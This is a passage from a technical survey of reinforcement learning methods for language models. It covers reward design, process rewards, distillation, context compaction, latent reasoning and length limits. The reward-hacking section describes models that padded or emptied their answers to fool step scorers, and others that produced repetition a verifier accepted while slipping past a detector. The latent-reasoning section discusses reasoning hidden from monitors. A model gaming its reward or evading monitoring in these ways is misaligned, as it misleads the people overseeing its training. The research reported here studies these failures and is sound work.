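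Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the usual formula. Each prompt has criteria $c_j$ with weights $w_j$, and the judge returns $V_j = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Suppose the chest-pain rubric gives 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for asking about other symptoms, 2 for plain language, and −4 for naming a drug dose without knowing the patient. An answer that advises the call in plain language but also names a dose scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3.

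*RUBAS* (2026) traces the method's use in medical and scientific reasoning, instruction following and multi-turn tasks. DeepSeek has taken the method furthest. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the scalar reward model of RLHF with the policy itself, which judges rollouts against rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the policy both to judge and to generate responses.

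Plesner and colleagues found that closer agreement with frontier models did not reliably make a judge better for training. In experiments that took more than 11,000 GPU-hours, they trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on medical, legal and financial questions, changing only the judge, and had three frontier models score the results. On the full medical test, the judge GPT oss 20B agreed with the frontier models more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training with GPT oss and 0.46 after training with Grok. It scored 0.45 after training with Gemma 4 26B, which costs 45 cents per thousand tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6.

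GRPO probably explains part of this. A judge that marks every answer to a prompt too harshly by the same amount produces exactly the same advantages as a fair one, so many of its errors cancel. Other errors still do harm. Training with the weak judge LFM2 24B left the smallest model well below its starting score. Using an untrained Qwen3 8B to judge the copy of itself being trained also made that copy worse, despite respectable agreement, which may be why DeepSeek trains the judging as well. Cost kept the study from training any model on the frontier judges' scores, so it is unknown how much worse the results are with a cheaper judge.

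### Scoring each step

All these rewards come at the end of a response. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which should help when an answer has thirty steps and one mistake. OpenAI researchers paid people to label individual steps of mathematics solutions as right or wrong, and published the labels as PRM800K. According to *StepWiser* (2025), a model trained on these labels beat an outcome-only model at choosing the best of many solutions, but labeling each step is too expensive for most purposes.

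Math-Shepherd replaced the annotators with sampling. A second model, the completer, takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times. The share of finished solutions with the right answer becomes the label for that step. This takes a lot of computation. OmegaPRM reduces it by using a binary search to find the first wrong step, according to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025).

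Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of labels. They tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions:

| Source of step labels | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
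|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| A language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

Sampling gives the best results on grade-school problems but does badly on olympiad ones, because it measures whether the completer succeeds rather than whether the step is right. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight completions per step and, in one version, called a step correct if any of them reached the right answer. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, that step passes with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. If the step is right but the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed, the step fails with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. The results fit this second kind of error, since the model trained on sampled labels correctly reported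 no error on only 41% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87% for the model trained on human labels.

Zhang and colleagues partly fixed the problem by keeping only the solutions where the judge and the sampling agreed on the first error. This left about 40% of the data, which worked roughly as well as the full set with the judge's labels. Sampled labels are poor at locating errors, but more importantly for reinforcement learning, they estimate the chance of success from a given point, at least when the completer continues the solution. This chance is the value function, which a critic is supposed to learn.

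Step scores have already been explored. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several lines of work, including PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels alone and updates its reward model as the policy changes. DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 but listed them among its unsuccessful attempts.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation goes one level finer. The student model writes its own rollout, and a stronger teacher model reads it and reports how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for choosing token $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

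$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, as in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026). If the student gave a token probability 0.2 and the teacher 0.5, the reward is +0.92. If the student gave it 0.6 and the teacher 0.1, the reward is −1.79. Ordinary distillation trains on text the teacher wrote, so the student never learns what to do after its own mistakes. Here the teacher comments on exactly those situations. It also has something to say when every answer in a group is wrong and GRPO learns nothing.

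The average of this reward over the student's own choices is the negative KL divergence between the student and the teacher. The average is at most zero, and it reaches zero only where the two models' probabilities are equal. The reward therefore trains the student to match the teacher's behavior, including its errors.

Several 2026 releases use the method to merge specialists. DeepSeek trained separate experts with GRPO for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled more than ten of them into one V4 model. Distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of its previous pipeline. Scoring only the token the student sampled gave noisy gradients and unstable training, so DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes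 two other cases. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash adds the teachers' token scores to ordinary outcome advantages. Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses earlier checkpoints from its own training as teachers to recover skills that later stages had weakened.

Merging specialist models by distillation saves less than it appears to, because the teachers must be trained first. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues that Song and Zheng report, distillation cost less than a fifth as much as the reinforcement learning for each field, but the total including the teachers was 1.14 to 1.19 times the cost of that reinforcement learning. Average scores were similar to those from merging the models' parameters or training on pooled rewards, though distillation kept more of each specialist's gains.

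The teacher also scores each token without information about how the episode ends, so a sensible-looking action that ruins a task forty turns later gets a full score (*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, 2026). And a weak student can produce text so unlike the teacher's own that the teacher's scores become unreliable (*Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). These are reasons to follow distillation with an outcome reward. Song and Zheng report that Li and colleagues found that distilling first and then running GRPO beat doing both at once on logic tasks, but by less or not at all in mathematics.

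This evidence is mixed for the dispute over neglected methods. The largest recent change in published recipes replaced one score per answer with one per token, a real departure from the default. But the underlying specialists still learn by GRPO, as expected under the second view.

### Which additions are safe

Developers often add smaller rewards to the main one, a practice called reward shaping. Yang and colleagues list additions for length, format, style, grammar and progress through a solution. Each is meant to speed up learning or tidy the output, but might also change which policy is best.

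Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 when this happens. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and at each step add

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a rollout of $T$ steps the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished text has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the prompt. Every answer to that prompt loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any addition without this form changes the best policy in some decision process.

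A length penalty doesn't meet the conditions for potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. Subtracting 0.0001 per token is like using a potential that falls as the text grows, but finished texts of different lengths then have different potentials, so the shaping terms don't cancel. Suppose that checking its work takes a model 3,000 extra tokens and raises its success rate from 60% to 80%. The check adds 0.2 to the expected reward but incurs a penalty of 0.3, so the best policy under the penalty skips it. Developers may want this trade-off, but they should be aware that a length penalty can introduce it.

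A format bonus also fails, though less seriously. If the model can use the required format without hurting its answers, some policy maximizes both correctness and format, and any policy that maximizes their sum must maximize each. The problem arises during training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, which magnifies a small bonus when no larger reward varies within the group. For example, if four answers are all wrong and one earns 0.1 for its format, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0, and the well-formatted wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four would get.

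The theorem also limits what shaping can achieve. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaped return from step $t$ onward is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline that depends only on the state. Safe shaping can therefore reduce noise in the gradient, as a critic does, but it doesn't change the average gradient. If the algorithm gives each answer only its total reward, as GRPO does, the added term cancels within the group and has no effect.

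### Reward hacking

When the reward is an imperfect stand-in for the goal, training can teach a model to earn reward without achieving the goal. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points for collecting items. The agent circled one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that process reward models encourage the same behavior if training adds up the step scores, as the standard definition of return does. For example, if a solution's steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.6, and the third is an error, the returns summed from each step onward are 1.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. The wrong step therefore has a positive return before any baseline is subtracted. Adding another harmless step worth 0.8 would raise the total, whether or not it helped solve the problem.

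Their alternative defines the return as the lowest score still to come, and as zero after the worst step. The four returns become −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. Padding the solution with easy steps no longer raises the return, because the solution is judged by its worst step. In practice, they approximate the minimum by reweighting the scores so that the lowest one dominates, which leaves the rest of the training code unchanged.

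They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, well below the 39.5% it started with. The model had learned to write introductory "thinking" steps, which scored well, and to leave the problem unsolved. With the minimum, training stayed stable much longer:

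| Reward | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
| Verifier only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus a verifier on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps as the runs with the verifier to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. The five-point lead in the last row may overstate the benefit of the combined reward, because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a 40-question test on which the model trained with the combined reward scored 82.5% and the one trained with the verifier scored 60%. On two other starting models, the combined reward led by 3.8 and 2.7 points, which is probably closer to its true benefit.

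Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the step scores kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to output "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or an empty reply, which could earn a high score because the reward model reads from left to right and can't detect that no solution follows. Using verified answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to stop this.

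Verifiers can also be exploited. In another of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined a verifier with doubled step scores, the verifier began accepting long, highly repetitive answers at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Using a repetition detector to mark such answers wrong hardly helped, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked answer quality with a measure not used in training and found that models exploit rubric rewards too. To counter this, it deletes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that no fixed template earns a high score from the judge. The judge scores all answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, which keeps the comparison within the group fair.

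### Several objectives at once

Each reward described so far is a single number, even when it combines twenty criteria. Yang and colleagues find that developers who want helpful, harmless, accurate and concise answers nearly always combine these aims in a weighted sum with fixed weights. They call the alternatives from classical multi-objective reinforcement learning largely unexplored for language models. One alternative is to train a single policy that takes the desired trade-off as an input.

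When the reward is a fixed weighted sum of scores, some balanced answers can never score highest, whatever the weights. For example, three possible answers might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for thoroughness and brevity. With weight $w$ on thoroughness and $1-w$ on brevity, the better of the two extremes scores at least 0.5 and the balanced answer always scores 0.4, so training will never favor the balanced answer, though many users would choose it.

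The best recent attempts address this indirectly. LEASH treats length as a constraint and adjusts the penalty as training proceeds. CriPO (Song and Zheng) works on rubrics. It looks for criteria that some answers in a group met but whose credit was lost in the total score, and it protects the behavior that met them, even in answers with a low overall score. For criteria that no answer met, it instead uses guidance from a teacher that has seen the criterion.

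Merging specialists is also a way to combine objectives, and DeepSeek's version still gives each teacher a weight. Song and Zheng report an analysis by Di and colleagues in which the divergence DeepSeek uses, applied to whole answers, amounts to multiplying the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, rather than summing rewards. A teacher that gives an answer almost no probability can then rule it out even with a small weight. That might suit a safety specialist, but it could be a nuisance if a coding specialist rules out a poem only because it was never trained on poetry. None of these methods lets a user choose the trade-off after training, which is the main attraction of the classical methods.

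### Tasks without a checkable answer

The other thinly covered area Yang and colleagues identify is open-ended work, such as fiction, where even human annotators disagree a lot. Rubrics have narrowed this gap. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that combining verifier rewards on closed problems with rubric rewards on open ones worked better than either alone. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites two attempts at open-ended text, Writing-Zero and RLMR, the second specifically for creative writing.

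A rubric's usefulness depends on the question. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that broad questions produce vague criteria. "Give advice on running a small shop" leads to a rubric such as "the advice is relevant," which nearly every answer satisfies. A model asked to narrow the question often invents a source or figure that no answer can match, so every answer fails and GRPO gets no signal. QUBRIC rewrites the question and the rubric together. It starts from key points in a teacher's answer, turns the question into a concrete scenario, writes criteria from the differences between the teacher's answers and the student's, and keeps only the question-rubric pairs from which the student can still learn.

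Rubric training works by narrowing an open question to a list of criteria. It suits medicine and law, where experts can agree on most of what a good answer contains, and the strongest measurements of it come from those fields. A short story can meet every criterion and still be dull. Progress in fiction is also hard to measure, because the judge that scores the final stories is usually another language model and may favor the same kinds of writing as the training judge. Plesner and colleagues had two human experts check 50 of their main reference judge's medical verdicts, and the experts found no errors, but two experts checking verdicts on fiction might not agree on what counts as an error.

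## State and action: what the model sees and what counts as one decision

The state is usually all the text so far, and the action is the next token. Both defaults work for a mathematics question, but they work less well for a task with hundreds of tool calls.

### The cost of keeping everything

Keeping the full history is cautious because it omits nothing the model has read or written, so nobody has to decide in advance what will matter later. However, each new token in a transformer attends to all the earlier ones, so $n$ tokens take about $n^2/2$ comparisons, and a text eight times as long takes 64 times as many. Memory use also grows, because the processor stores data for every earlier token. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Markovian Thinker* that a single million-token rollout would fill the memory of an H100 processor, even for a model with only 1.5 billion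 parameters.

Agents also face a hard limit. File contents, error messages and the model's own reasoning pile up until they fill the context window, the longest text the model can take in, and the episode then stops whether or not the task is done. Yang and colleagues list ways to stretch the window, such as modified position encodings and cheaper forms of attention. Other methods shrink the state instead:

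| Approach | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The task, a written summary and the latest turns | The details of earlier turns |
| Erasing finished reasoning | The result of each subproblem | The steps that led to it |
| Fixed carryover | The question and the last few thousand tokens | Everything in between |
| Continuous thoughts | A few vectors per reasoning step | The readable reasoning |

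### Compaction as part of training

Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary so that a long task can continue. It began mostly as a feature of the software around an already trained model. In reinforcement-learning terms, it changes the transition rule. An ordinary action adds one token to the state, but finishing a summary replaces the state with a much shorter text. The model writes the summary, so the summary's tokens are also actions that training can improve.

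*Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm called SUPO, which periodically summarizes an agent's tool use during training. SUPO raised success rates on function-calling and search tasks without a longer working context. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to coding agents with 30 and 106 billion parameters. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the software prompts the model to summarize the goal, the work done, the unresolved errors and the likely next steps. The rollout then continues from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns. A rollout can be summarized up to three times, and all its parts share the same final reward.

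Li and colleagues first checked how much the summary matters. They kept one model as the programmer and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then compared several ways of training, with these results (in percent) on 200 SWE-bench tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

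| Training | Compaction in the test | SWE-bench, 30B | Terminal-Bench, 30B | SWE-bench, 106B | Terminal-Bench, 106B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | No | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| No reinforcement learning | Yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | No | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Without compaction | Yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries not trained | Yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
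| With compaction, summaries trained | Yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the smaller model worse at working from summaries. Training with compaction fixed this on SWE-bench. Training the summaries themselves added less than two points on SWE-bench, which is within the noise of a 200-task test, but it added 7.8 and 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench. Trained summaries also grew longer and more detailed during training, while untrained ones shrank.

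A longer context window did not fully substitute for compaction. The 106-billion-parameter model scored 64.0% and 22.1% when trained and tested with 160,000 tokens of context and no compaction. The comparison somewhat favors compaction, because a rollout with three summaries could total about 320,000 tokens.

The final reward is a weak training signal for summaries, because a missing file path may not cause a failure until fifty turns later. *FoldAct* (2025) describes how training can collapse as a result. Poor summaries omit important facts, rewards fall, and the updated model writes even worse summaries. *FoldAct* adds a separate reward for keeping information that led to success, and *RECAP* (2026) adds a signal based on how much the model's behavior changes after compaction. Li and colleagues chose not to score summaries separately, since a hand-designed score may miss details that matter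 later. In *ECHO* (2026), the model keeps the latest three turns and selects up to eight older ones instead of relying on a single summary. This allows up to 192,000 tokens of interaction within a 32,000-token context.

Compaction has reached large-scale production with CompactionRL, which is used to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. Small experiments may understate the method's value. *ACM* (2026) reports that better context management has a measurable effect only once a model can sustain a long, difficult rollout, and points out that SUPO and two similar methods, MEM1 and AgentFold, were tested on smaller models and shorter or narrower tasks. Compaction also makes rollouts from the same prompt harder to compare, which matters for the choice between a critic and a group baseline.

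### Erasing finished work and carrying over a fixed amount

Reasoning often contains self-contained subproblems whose steps are useless once the answer is known. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, teach a model to mark where a subproblem starts, where its answer starts and where the answer ends. When the last marker appears, a fixed rule deletes the working:

$$\text{context} + \text{working} + \text{answer} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{context} + \text{answer}$$

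Subproblems can contain further subproblems, just as one function in a program can call another. On a ten-variable logic problem that requires trying many combinations of values, this method cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. With it, a transformer with only 25 million parameters and a 2,048-token window solved 97% of five-by-five Einstein puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues.

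These gains come from imitation, not reinforcement learning. Yang, Srebro and colleagues wrote programs that solve the puzzles and print their steps with the markers in the right places, then trained the model to imitate the output. Few real tasks come with such a program. *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding* applies the pattern to agents and does use reinforcement learning. The agent branches off to handle a subtask and, when finished, keeps only a short account of the outcome. It receives extra rewards for dividing the task sensibly.

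Delethink, a method from Aghajohari and colleagues, uses no markers and cuts reasoning into chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000. The model has to restate anything else it will need later before the cut. Five chunks allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, and compute grows linearly with the length of the reasoning rather than quadratically.

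Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 40,000 competition problems, once with Delethink and once with an ordinary 24,000-token history. The Delethink model matched or beat the other on three mathematics contests. When allowed to think for longer than in training, it kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the other leveled off. At the 24,000-token limit used in training, Delethink was only modestly faster, taking 215 seconds per training step instead of 248.5, because attention isn't yet the main part of the computation in a small model at that length. For an average thinking length of about 95,000 tokens, they estimate that training would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without it.

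Delethink has been tested on larger models only without training. GPT-OSS 120B, run in 16,000-token chunks, solved 161 questions in a graduate-level science test, compared with 159 when it kept its full history. The method is more limited on crosswords, because the solver has to remember every word already in the grid and deletion can remove some of them. It also has not been shown to work for agents, whose most important information may be in a file they read a hundred turns ago. A summary can deliberately preserve that information, but a fixed cut loses it unless the model happens to repeat it in the text that is kept.

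### Reasoning in vectors

The most radical change to the state replaces text with hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a language model's last layer produces before the model picks a token. Normally the model converts this vector to a token and reads the token back in, which discards most of what the vector contained. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) instead feed the vector straight back in as the next input. They call their method COCONUT and the vectors continuous thoughts. Training is again supervised, starting with written solutions and replacing more of the written steps with vectors at each stage.

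Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it scored 34.1% with continuous thoughts, 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with no reasoning. On ProsQA, a logic test that requires searching through a network of facts, it scored 97.0% with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with written reasoning. The continuous thoughts probably account for little of that lead, because the model scored 95.5% after the same staged training without them.

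Reinforcement learning is hard to apply here because the policy gradient needs the probability of each action. A token has one, but a vector that the network simply computes does not. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, construct a substitute. They run the same step several times with random parts of the network switched off, treat the resulting vectors as samples from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and score the vector $h$ that the rollout used by

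$$-\frac{\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{a term that depends only on } \sigma$$

Training moves $\mu$ toward $h$ if the answer was right and away from $h$ if it was wrong. The method raised the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts in all 12 combinations of model and test, by up to 12 points. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose much less, by 0.1 to 2.7 points. The models tested had at most about a billion parameters. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) found no evidence that a chess model trained to think in vectors relied on the content of those thoughts, before or after reinforcement learning.

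Continuous thoughts also leave overseers without a written chain of thought to read. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in an issue brief that opaque latent reasoning would make models harder to monitor. It advises developers, other things being equal, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought until interpretability tools can offer similar insight. Probing the vectors can still reveal some reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work by Ramjee that used this method to detect misaligned reasoning in a deliberately corrupted COCONUT-style model, even when its answers looked normal. But probing requires a trained probe and access to the model's internals, neither of which is needed to read a written chain of thought.

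The question became more practical in September 2026. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. A TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique recurrent depth. In published designs of that name, the model passes its hidden state through the same layers several times before it writes each token. It still outputs tokens with known probabilities, so the usual policy gradient works unchanged. If the reports are right, a frontier model now uses latent computation in a form that avoids the main obstacle to training COCONUT.

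### What an agent cannot see

When a model answers a mathematics question, the text so far contains all the information that matters for what comes next. But an agent repairing a program sees only a list of files, the few it has opened and a test log. The unopened files, the contents of the database and other users' recent changes also affect what happens next. Researchers call this a partially observed decision process because the agent's observations reveal only part of the environment's state.

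The full history contains all the evidence the agent has, so in principle no other state built from the same observations can be better. A summary can lose some of that evidence. Sometimes this matters little because the agent can reopen a forgotten file. Li and colleagues found that their model made fewer tool calls once training covered its summaries, which they attribute partly to less repeated exploration. But reopening a web page doesn't recover the lost evidence if the page has changed.

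Tool outputs appear in the same text as the model's own words, but they aren't actions, because the model didn't choose them. Let $h_t$ be the history before turn $t$, $a_t$ what the model writes and $o_t$ what the tool returns. Given the prompt, the log-probability of a rollout is

$$\log P(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \log p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The second sum describes the environment and doesn't depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient. In practice, developers mask the tool outputs, so that the model receives them as input but they are left out of the loss. Without the mask, a successful rollout would make the model more likely to write the tool's text itself, for example by inventing a test result instead of running the test. Training a model to predict tool outputs can be useful separately, as a way of learning a model of the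 environment.

### How many decisions a task contains

Suppose an agent finishes a task in 64 turns and writes 65,000 tokens, about 1,016 per turn. The number of decisions depends entirely on the definition of an action:

| One action is | Decisions | Options for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| A token | 65,000 | About 128,000 |
| A chunk of 8 tokens | 8,125 | About $7 \times 10^{40}$ |
| A turn | 64 | Every possible message |
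| A subgoal lasting 4 turns | 16 | Every possible subgoal |
| The whole rollout | 1 | Every possible rollout |

If tools had written half of the 65,000 tokens, the model would have made 32,500 token-level decisions but still 64 turn-level decisions.

Redrawing these boundaries does not by itself change what the model learns if every token gets the same credit. The boundaries matter when an algorithm calculates something for each action. For example, a critic would have 64 values to estimate instead of 65,000, and turn-level advantages can distinguish a useful search from a useless one.

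Treating several tokens as one action also affects clipping, because their importance ratios multiply. If an update makes each token of an eight-token chunk 3% more likely, each token's ratio is 1.03, well below PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2, but the ratio for the whole chunk is $1.03^8 = 1.27$, which is over the limit. For a 1,016-token turn, a rise of just 0.1% per token gives a ratio of 2.76. An algorithm that treats turns as actions therefore can't simply keep the clipping range designed for tokens.

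### Restricting the options

Constrained decoding keeps the token as the action and removes some of the options. At each step, a program works out the set $\mathcal{A}(s)$ of tokens that a grammar or a list of valid commands permits, sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \pi_\theta(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in \mathcal{A}(s)$$

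Suppose an agent about to name a tool gives probability 0.3 to the first token of a weather tool's name, 0.1 to the first token of a calendar tool's name, and 0.6 to tokens that start no valid name. Masking removes the invalid tokens and rescales the rest, so the two tools get 0.75 and 0.25. Yang and colleagues describe masks that enforce a grammar and masks that allow only an API's valid names and parameters.

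The guarantee covers only syntax, so the agent can still call the wrong tool. In reinforcement learning, the training code has to apply the same mask. Otherwise, the importance ratio for the weather tool would be 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 instead of 1 before any update. Commercial services already offer constrained decoding for fixed formats such as JSON, but training usually still leaves the whole vocabulary available and penalizes malformed calls through the reward. This wastes some rollouts at the start, but fewer as the model learns the format.

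### Subgoals and learned actions

People plan a software repair in steps larger than a word, and classical reinforcement learning has long used hierarchical methods, which choose a subgoal first and then the actions that serve it. The mildest version for language models, HICRA (hierarchy-aware credit assignment), keeps the single token as the action. It gives more weight in the update to tokens that steer the reasoning, such as "let's try another approach", than to tokens that carry out a routine calculation.

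*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) builds on the HiPER method. Its agent writes a subgoal in words, makes several tool calls to achieve it and then writes the next one, and the training algorithm estimates advantages at both levels. It is difficult to get the agent to change subgoals at the right time. Rewriting the subgoal every turn gains nothing over ordinary turn-level actions, but if the agent never rewrites it, it may pursue a plan that has already failed.

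Other researchers want the model to discover its own larger actions. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025) looks for hidden variables that explain stretches of expert behavior, for instance in code, and trains the model to imitate the experts with those variables filled in. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a controller that acts on a model's internal activations and whose choices each last for many steps. This "internal RL" learned from sparse rewards where ordinary fine-tuning failed, because there are fewer choices to get right. If a task needs the right choice at four points with ten options each, random exploration succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, while a random search over hundreds of individual tokens would almost never succeed. However, the internal RL experiments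 used grid worlds and simulated robots, where a model doesn't start with the broad competence of a pretrained language model.

BWArea and its successor CoLA apply learned actions to language. According to Yang and colleagues, one network infers from existing text which latent action could have produced each continuation. A policy then learns to choose among these actions, and a second network turns each choice into tokens. If each action yields one token, the example task still contains 65,000 decisions, but the policy chooses from a small learned set rather than from 128,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues note that both methods have been validated only at moderate scale.

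Latent actions are harder to adopt than compaction. A summary is ordinary text, which a pretrained model already writes fairly well, so reinforcement learning starts with something that works. Latent actions have to be learned before they can help, and they have to improve on ordinary tokens, for which pretraining has already taught the model good probabilities. Even CompactionRL, which handles an agent's history turn by turn, computes its loss one token at a time.

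## When an episode ends and how delay is discounted

In classical reinforcement learning, the environment usually ends the episode when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of steps. A language model ends its own episode by writing the end-of-sequence token, unless it reaches the length limit first.

Stopping is therefore an action that training can make more or less likely. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of stopping after every token. If that chance is 0.1%, its answers average 1,000 tokens. Lowering it to 0.05%, a change too small to notice at any single token, doubles the average to 2,000.

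Yang and colleagues point out that longer answers during training leave room for the model to correct itself, but use more compute and memory, accumulate errors and reach the length limit more often. A rollout cut off at the limit usually counts as a failure, even if its reasoning was sound.

### Four ways to limit length

The simplest control is a hard cutoff. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts each response off at a set number of tokens before the verifier checks it, so a correct answer that comes after the cutoff earns 0. The prompt states the limit, which drops from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000 over successive rounds of GRPO. The limit applies only during training, and the models still wrote more than 5,000 tokens per problem when tested on AIME, the hardest of the four tests.

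A cutoff punishes careful reasoning that ran out of room as severely as rambling. Experiments in *DAPO* (2025) suggest that this noise matters. Leaving truncated answers out of the loss raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. DAPO also adds a graduated penalty to its usual reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the penalty is

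$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le 16{,}384 \\ (16{,}384 - n)/4{,}096 & 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & n > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

So a right answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5 instead of 1. Adding this penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. But in *VL Norm* (2025), neither technique helped a 3-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number puzzle. Leaving out truncated answers led to the longest responses, probably because nothing discouraged them. The graduated penalty led to the shortest responses and limited exploration.

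A third method lets the user choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each prompt, with a budget drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If the budget is $n^*$ and the answer has $n$ tokens, the reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|n^* - n|$$

so a correct answer that misses its budget by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. A second version treats the budget as a maximum. It gives a correct answer 0.5 for landing exactly on the budget, more for finishing early and less for running over. On mathematics, average length came within about 3% of the request, though on unfamiliar kinds of task the error was 20% to 40%. The exact version scored about one point below a comparable model trained without length control, and the maximum version matched it. The method has reached at least one company's model: the *HyperCLOVA X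 THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both rewards and budgets of up to 16,384 tokens.

All these penalties have a strength that someone must choose in advance. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, instead set a target for the average length, $n^*$, and let training adjust the strength, $\lambda$:

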